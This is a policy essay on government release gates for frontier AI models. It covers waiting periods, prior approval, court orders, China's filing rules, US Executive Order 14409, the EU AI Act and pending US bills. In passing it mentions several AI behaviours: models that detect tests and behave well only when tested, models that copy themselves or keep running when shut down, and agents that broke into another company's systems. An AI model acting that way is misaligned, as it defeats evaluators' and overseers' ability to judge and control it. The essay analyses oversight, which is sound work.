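American drug law shows how much a deadline can matter. *Certified Safe* recounts that under a 1938 law, the Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to refuse a new drug. If it did nothing, the company could start selling. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the agency's approval before any sale.

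Executive Order 14409 asks participating developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before trusted partners first receive them. A thorough outside evaluation often takes 20 business days or more, which would leave almost no time to retest the model after the developer fixes a fault.

The law also has to set when the period begins. If it begins when the developer files its report, the developer can file an incomplete one and wait for the period to end. But if the authority must first accept the report as complete, it can delay a release indefinitely by asking for more. American merger law uses a compromise. The agencies normally have 30 days, but if they make a detailed request for documents, the merger can't proceed until the companies have complied and a further period has passed.

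An appeal can take longer than a model's commercial life. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 and Astra in September, so a developer that won its appeal after a year might have no further use for the model. It therefore matters whether the model stays off the market during the appeal. Under recommendations for California, described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an emergency stop order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would also have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The same rules could apply to refusals at a release gate.

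Appeals tend to correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals. A developer knows when its model has been refused and can afford lawyers, while the people whom a wrongly approved model will harm usually don't yet know that they will be harmed.

A government without a procedure may still intervene, and more abruptly. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newly released model Fable 5, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. According to De Mooy, Anthropic's frontier models were shut down for 19 days as a result. She argues that a properly governed review needs published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and accountability. Otherwise it depends on companies' relationships with officials, and often on politics.

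### Four designs

| Design | What stops a release | If the authority does nothing | Who loses when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Nothing | The developer releases | The public |
| Waiting period | An objection before the deadline | The developer releases after the deadline | The developer if the authority can extend the deadline, otherwise the public |
| Prior approval | The lack of an approval | The model stays off the market | The developer and would-be users |
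| Court order | A judge's order | The developer releases | The public |

Under a **notice-only** rule, the developer tells the authority or the public about a model and its risks, and may then release it. Many governments now require something close to this, though it is not strictly a gate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. A notice creates a record that investigators and courts can use later. But the release goes ahead even if the developer never ran an important test, and the public bears the risk.

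A release gate can take the form of a waiting period, as merger control does in many countries. In the European Union, companies notify the European Commission of a large merger and may not complete it during the review. The first phase normally lasts 25 working days, and the Commission can then open a longer investigation and forbid the deal. If the Commission misses the deadline, the law treats the merger as approved.

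This design suits an authority with few staff, because they can let routine cases through and concentrate on the worrying ones. If a developer withholds evidence, the authority can extend the deadline until the developer answers, which delays the developer. But if evidence is missing because the authority lacks the skill or computing power to run a test, the deadline passes and the public bears the risk. This is a serious danger for AI, where a single set of tests can take weeks.

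Under **prior approval**, the developer can't release a model until the authority approves it, however long that takes, as with new drugs. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, describes a bill that would require this for certain advanced models. Missing evidence counts against the developer, which gives it a strong reason to supply what it has. But when a weak application holds up a safe model, the people who would have benefited also lose, and they have no control over the application's quality. An authority without enough evaluators could also block models in which nobody had found a fault.

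Under a **court-order gate**, the developer may release unless the authority persuades a judge to stop it. In Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, only the Commerce Department could request the order, and only a federal judge in Washington, D.C. could grant it. Requiring a court order protects developers from an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons, but the authority has to prove its case with evidence that is mostly in the developer's hands.

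A court order can also come too late. To help prevent this, the draft requires outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. But an authority that learns of a danger on the day of release would still need time to prepare a case. If the developer has already published the weights, an order cannot recall the copies. A court-order system would work better with a short waiting period before each release.

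### Conditional release and GPT-6 Astra

An authority can also approve a model with limits on who may use it and for what. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows what such limits could look like, although OpenAI itself wrote the standard, judged the evidence, chose the limits and set the date.

On 1 September, two days before the rollout began, the company announced Astra's Critical rating for hacking, the first it had given to any model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and concluded that they now reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It imposed four main limits:

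- Only a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra for advanced hacking work at first. More defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- Other users got a version with stronger protections. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- For accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk, the model refused a wider range of requests, and monitoring took in more of the user's activity.
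- The monitors that follow Astra's reasoning and actions could stop a task. In ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the user might be able to review the action and continue. For customers using Astra through their own software, the task would stop.

OpenAI warned that these limits would also sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

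Fortune (2026) reported that the alpha testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. An authority could have imposed the same limits, and it could also have required the testers' names, checked whether they were suitable and penalised any breach of the limits.

A gate would make the biggest difference when OpenAI wanted to loosen the limits. The company can do so whenever it chooses, and it said from the start that it planned to expand access and reduce interruptions. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws and also rated Critical, to selected customers of another programme, Daybreak Red. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers of that programme within weeks.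 Under a gate with conditions, OpenAI would have needed permission for each expansion, and the authority could first have asked what the earlier users had done with the model.

Conditions like these would not work for an open-weight model, which users run themselves.

### A worked decision

The following example shows how an authority might turn a test result into a decision. All of its numbers are invented.

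Suppose that 2 percent of the models that come to the gate are dangerous. A test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models, and also 5 percent of the safe ones by mistake. Out of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 9,800 are safe:

- The test flags 160 of the dangerous models and 490 of the safe ones, 650 in all. A flagged model is therefore dangerous with a probability of 160/650, or 24.6 percent.
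- The remaining 40 dangerous models pass, along with 9,310 safe ones, 9,350 in all. A model that passes is dangerous with a probability of 40/9,350, or 0.43 percent.

About three-quarters of the flagged models are safe, even though the test makes few mistakes, because safe models are so much more common.

The authority must then weigh the benefits lost by withholding a model against the harm that releasing it could cause. Suppose that withholding the model loses benefits worth C, that releasing it causes harm of 100 × C if it is dangerous, and that withholding it prevents all of this harm. If the model is dangerous with probability p, releasing it causes an expected harm of p × 100 × C. Withholding is the better choice when this is greater than C, or when p is above 1 percent.

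An untested model, at 2 percent, is above that line, so the authority should withhold it. A flagged model is far above the line. A model that passes, at 0.43 percent, is below the line, so a pass justifies release.

If the test catches only 40 percent of dangerous models, perhaps because some of them detect the test and behave well, it flags 80 of the 200 and passes the other 120. The probability that a model is dangerous after a pass is then 120/(120 + 9,310), or 1.27 percent, which is above 1 percent, so a pass no longer justifies release. With the other numbers unchanged, the test has to catch at least about 53 percent of dangerous models for a pass to justify release.

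The total cost for all 10,000 models, measured in units of C, leads to the same conclusion:

| Policy | Test catches 80 percent | Test catches 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Withhold every model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Release only models that pass | 4,650 | 12,570 |

With the weaker test, releasing the models that pass leads to a greater expected loss than withholding everything. Releasing them with conditions could be better than both. Suppose that limits on users halve the expected harm from a model that has passed the weaker test, from 1.27 C to about 0.64 C, but impose a loss of 0.2 C on honest users. The total expected loss is then about 0.84 C, less than under full release or withholding.

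The legal standard can also change the result. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If the authority had to prove to that standard that a flagged model was dangerous, it would lose every case in this example, because 24.6 percent is below half. Yet withholding would be the better choice for all these models. A law that relies on court orders would therefore have to let judges act on a serious risk of harm, without proof that the harm is likely.

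Nobody knows the real values of the inputs:

- **The share of dangerous models.** Developers have released few frontier models, and experts disagree about which of them could have caused a catastrophe. If the true share were 0.5 percent, even an untested model would be below the 1 percent line.
- **The share of dangerous models that the test catches.** To measure it, testers need models that they already know are dangerous. They can create some on purpose, but these may be easier to catch than a model that became dangerous by accident.
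- **The false alarm rate.** Testers could estimate it from older models that have been in public use for years without serious harm, but newer models may behave differently in the test.
- **The ratio of harm to the cost of delay.** A developer can estimate its lost sales, but not the value of a medical discovery that comes a few months late. The harm could be anything from one hacked company to thousands of deaths. If it were 1,000 times the cost of delay, withholding would pay above 0.1 percent, and even a pass on the stronger test would not justify release.
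- **How much harm a delay prevents.** If a competitor releases a similar model the following week, a delay may prevent little. If it prevents only half of the harm, the line rises to 2 percent, and a pass on the weaker test justifies release again.

Without a test result, the authority can use only the first, fourth and fifth inputs. With the original numbers, an untested model should stay off the market, as it would under prior approval. If only 0.5 percent of models were dangerous, releasing an untested model would be the better choice, as happens under notice only. Legislators who choose between these designs are therefore guessing how common dangerous models are and how much harm they could do.

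## Pre-release review that governments already run

China, the United States and the European Union already review AI models around the time of release. China requires approval before a chatbot is offered to the public. The United States asks developers for early access, but its reviewers have no formal power to block a release. In the European Union, developers report on their most powerful models, and the European Commission can act once a model is on the market.

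| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Offering a generative AI service to the public | Hacking ability above a secret threshold, if the developer takes part | Putting a very large general-purpose model on the market |
| What the developer submits | A safety assessment, test questions and lists of blocked words | Access to the model | A report on risks and safeguards |
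| Who tests | The developer or a firm it hires, then officials | Federal agencies | The developer and, in most cases, an outside evaluator |
| How long it takes | No fixed limit; often months | Up to 30 days | No waiting period |
| Whether officials can stop a release | Yes | Not under the executive order, but export controls have had that effect | Only after the model reaches the market |

### China's filing system

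China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Before a company offers the public in mainland China a service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people, it must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, however capable they are.

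The company tests its own service or hires someone to do it. It sends the regulator's provincial office the results, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the rules its staff used to label training data. The provincial office examines these documents and passes them to the national regulator. Officials also test the models by entering questions. One company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were never clear, and that the whole process took months.

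China's national cybersecurity standards committee set numerical pass marks in February 2024, in a technical document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document requires the following tests:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |
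| Training data, screened by software | 10 percent of the data | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

The last test discourages developers from making the model refuse all sensitive questions to pass the other tests. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might otherwise block entirely.

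Under these pass marks, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Small samples also let some models pass by luck. A model that refuses 93 percent of forbidden questions falls short of the required 95 percent, but it would reach that mark in about one in ten samples of 300 questions. If its developer drew three samples and reported only the best, the model would pass more than a quarter of the time. Officials also ask their own questions, which provides some protection against this.

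The document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in services where accuracy matters most. The first group includes subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The document also tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse of models to write malicious software or make biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for these additional dangers, so a model could pass every required test and still be able to break into a well-defended network.

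China's regulator counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of them filed that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The total has grown since. A company that builds its product on a model somebody else has already filed can usually go through a lighter local registration. China has shown that a government can run a release gate for hundreds of services. But its review relies mostly on questions whose answers a person can mark as acceptable or not, which takes far less time and skill than testing for the hacking and biology capabilities that concern other governments.

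### The American executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a review in which a developer may do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model".
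2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the classified hacking test to decide which models are covered, and must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) concludes that developers have little ability to challenge a designation, because the order does not define the standard and the record is classified.

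Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn from widely distributed ones, so the models' scores stop reflecting real ability. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it does not require keeping the threshold secret.

The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify as covered. The American centre might still test it under its separate agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from safety, such as whether a model's behaviour matches human values, towards security against attack. President Biden's broader 2023 order contained some similar tasks, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

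Early access for trusted partners is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get the same model. A power grid operator, for example, could use a new model to check the software that runs the grid. The order elsewhere mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get better defensive tools. But it provides no criteria for choosing partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out. Early access is also commercially valuable, so a government that helps choose the partners can favour some companies over others.

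Drafts of the order had reportedly given the government 90 days. Mondaq calls the cut to 30 the most significant change in the final version and describes it as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Ninety days would have left time to retest a model after a repair, which 30 days barely allow. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 69 days after it first previewed GPT-5.6, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than a model remained its developer's best.

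### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the detailed rules, known as the framework, by the early-August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, security and intellectual property during government access, and to identify the trusted partners. The order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it.

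The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Officials went through the framework with industry staff that day, but companies without an invitation still did not know what it contained. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then the legal group Protect Democracy had sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group had asked for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New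 De Facto AI* (2026) said the framework was still not public on 13 October, and it does not appear to have been published since.

Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models the government has reviewed, what it found or whether any developer changed a model as a result. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Officials also told the American centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This may partly explain why the centre stopped publishing.

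The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers could decline to take part and that the criteria could be too narrow. It notes that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations will do the technical work. If federal systems hold sensitive details about many unreleased models, those systems become an attractive target for spies and thieves.

### Whether the American review is voluntary

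The order states that its section on model review does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only what officials can base on that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

The administration used one of those other powers ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led to the 19-day shutdown. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch and had limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

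The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing in practice because, after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group and a critic of Trump. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October one on the unpublished framework. But the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion. In its *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI limited its launch, the writer recalled predicting an "involuntary" system of preapproval when Trump signed the order.

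The government has made one developer withdraw a model, and another delayed a launch when asked, but this does not show that every developer must wait for permission. Outsiders don't know whether any company has refused a request without consequences. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, since a cautious launch of a model with strong hacking abilities protects the company too.

For a developer, an informal system like this can be worse than a formal licence, because a company refused a licence would normally get reasons and a chance to appeal, while a company that agrees to a request has no decision to appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it is mainly concerned that a president could secretly favour a company in which he had invested, or give one political party's organisation early access to a model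 before an election. It does not claim that either has happened. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

The voluntary design may not last. On 4 October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), it has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI.

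### Washington's request to test before London

Until September 2026, American developers could give the UK's AI Security Institute an unreleased model whenever they chose. That month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official told Politico that the companies are American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official said the administration wanted to review the models and make sure that American systems were secure before its partners received them.

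A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately responded. The British government did not criticise the request and said that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that "no country can tackle" these risks alone.

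Anthropic had already released one model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The two cases are consistent with a policy of American testing first, but the Astra test rules out a complete ban on sharing.

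On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, although Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether the institute has received everything it missed. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he also acknowledged that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

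The United States has an understandable reason to test first, because a model that can find flaws in American government systems is sensitive even in an ally's hands. But if the American review uses all 30 days, a developer must either delay its launch for the British tests or let the British institute start after release. The public would also lose information, since the institute still publishes findings about named models and the American centre has largely stopped. The dispute also showed that voluntary access is weak. A request from another government was enough to put the institute's access in doubt, although no law had changed and no company had publicly withdrawn from its agreement.

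### The European Union's report and later powers

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one-tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore know about a model well before its release.

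The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it complies.

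Under the Code, a developer sends the AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards. It must also justify the decision to release by explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Unlike the Chinese standard, the Code sets no numerical pass marks for these risks, so each developer sets and explains its own limits.

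The Code also expects independent outside evaluators to test the model for each of these risks, with two exceptions:

- **A similar or safer model.** The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is no more dangerous, for the risk in question, than one that has already gone through a full assessment.
- **No suitable evaluator.** The developer can go ahead without one if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

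Both exceptions are sensible, since few organisations can do this work and not every minor update needs a new outside evaluation. But in each case the developer is the first to judge whether the exception applies. Whether a new model is "safer" can depend on the test. Astra looked more restrained than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's hacking test but less restrained in the British one. A developer that relied only on its own result could claim the first exception for a model that an outside evaluator would have found more dangerous.

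Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents from a developer. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access through the developer's servers or to the source code. An evaluation may follow a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation of the audit rule in Illinois.

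The developer may release the model on the day it submits the report, without waiting for an answer, so these powers do not amount to prior approval. If the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days after release, as long as it sends a shorter interim version first. Of the four designs described earlier, the European system is notice only, with strong powers afterwards. The Commission has to identify a problem, gather evidence and make its case while people are using the model.

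The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any model under these powers by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a procedure that may involve requests for information, an evaluation and talks with the developer, so this is weak evidence about the Commission's willingness to act. The threat of a recall may also affect a developer's decisions before release, but nobody outside the company would see that.

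American restrictions could also keep some models out of the Commission's reach, because its powers over a model depend on the developer offering it in the European Union. A developer that supplies a model only to organisations in the United States, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1, does not have to send the Commission a report on it, even though an attack carried out with the model could still harm Europeans.

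## Bills that would let a government block a release

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that lets the US government block the release of an AI model. Under Executive Order 14409, the government only requests early access from developers, and members of both parties want to replace that request with a legal requirement. Their bills range from requiring a few weeks' access for government testers to banning the release of any advanced model without a permit.

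### Access before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying them, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). The department would consider civil liberties and worker protection as well as national security, a far broader review than the hacking test in the executive order.

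According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment, and developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and own some of the country's fastest computers, so it already has some expertise and equipment. But 90 days is very short, given that the UK's AI Security Institute took five months to build a single hacking test. Hawley's office describes the developer's main duty as handing over information, so the bill is closer to a notification requirement with heavy fines than to a requirement for approval before release.

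Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The agency would also run a secure site where critical infrastructure operators, such as water companies, could test how unreleased models affect their systems.

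The agency could not refuse the release. It would share "voluntary security guidance", which the developer could ignore. The penalty, which starts at $100,000 a day, applies only to a developer that fails to give access on time. After a notice of violation, a developer could avoid a lawsuit by withdrawing the model and giving the agency access within seven days. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the minimum daily fine is about 0.2 percent of daily revenue, so it would barely affect a decision to launch if a court imposed only the minimum.

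Warner's bill defines a frontier model by its abilities instead of the computing power used to train it. It covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A new board of officials and outside experts would develop tests for these abilities. Until the board finished them, each developer would have to judge whether its own model was covered.

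The bill had no co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*. Warner then introduced a second bill with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked its passage in September.

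A thorough outside evaluation often takes 20 or more working days. A 21-day period contains only 15. A 45-day period contains at least 31, which would leave about two weeks to fix a fault and test the model again.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in the House with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, including while it is still in training or used only inside the company. Developers would not need permission to release a model, so the Secretary would have to act before the release to block it.

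The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds its licensed verifiers would apply (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). Under a literal reading, the risk must be present, but the harm could be years away. The definition therefore gives the Secretary more room than the word "imminent" suggests, though a court might read the word more strictly. Unlike the verifiers, the Secretary does not have to weigh the model's benefits.

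The procedure leads from a provisional order to a final one:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
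3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the decision on the hearing if that is sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary may issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding each time.

A developer could therefore lose 135 days before the first renewal, about twice the 69 days between OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 and the start of Astra's release.

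Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Until then, the developer's only other recourse would be a hearing in the department that had issued the order. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the order was lawful. The Secretary could not issue another on the same facts, which limits the abuse, but the first order could still spoil a launch.

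The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judge may overturn the order if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", the usual test for federal agency decisions. Under this test, the judge considers whether the official reasoned properly from the evidence, and must uphold a reasonable order even if the judge would have decided differently.

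The Secretary could also limit an order to particular users or uses, or to versions without certain safeguards. The department could then stop an unfiltered model while the public kept access to a filtered one. The penalty would be up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

One clause would require officials, including the president, to use this procedure if they want to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to strike down a restriction imposed for that reason in any other way. This would make it harder to repeat the export-control order of June 2026 that led to the shutdown of Anthropic's models, but officials could still issue a similar order by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival.

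Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) adds that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Because that power depends on an incident, it would do little to hold back a first release.

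### The Senate negotiators' draft

Cruz was negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, when he blocked the AI Safety Board bill. Its terms are known mainly from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised that report in mid-September, when the senators had not yet published a text.

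The draft would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, without having to bring a case in court. A company could challenge that decision in federal court.

The negotiators were still discussing how strong the blocking power should be and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. If the final bill covered only those, it would leave out hacking, the risk OpenAI rates as Critical for Astra.

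Warner was still reviewing the bill in mid-September and did not endorse it as a first step. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he objected that much of it concerned reporting on incidents after they had happened: "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back." His objection is hard to reconcile with a draft built around a power to block releases. The text may have changed during the talks, or the blocking power may have been a small part of it.

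*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who considered this the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. But the Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, October).

### A permit for every advanced model

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of these bills that would create a full system of prior approval. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced its introduction on 23 September. Tom's Guide reports that the bill would set up a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and its approval before deploying each one. The bill would pause advanced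 AI development until the department existed.

The department could inspect models before release and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets connected with the violation.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, so its definition of the term determines which systems could never get a permit. The sponsors' early summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), included systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" and those able to dominate humans. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria from the bill, such as the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation,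 and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

Some existing models come close to meeting the first two criteria. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, and developers use their models to help with AI research. The ban could cover models that people use today if meeting one criterion were enough. If a system had to meet all of them, the ban might not apply to any yet, and the permits would be the main restriction. Companies would need to know which reading applied before they trained their next model.

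Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, reportedly plans one of his own. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until Congress put federal protections in place. It would also make it a crime for AI company employees to deploy an unauthorised system or disable its safeguards.

### Anthropic's own draft

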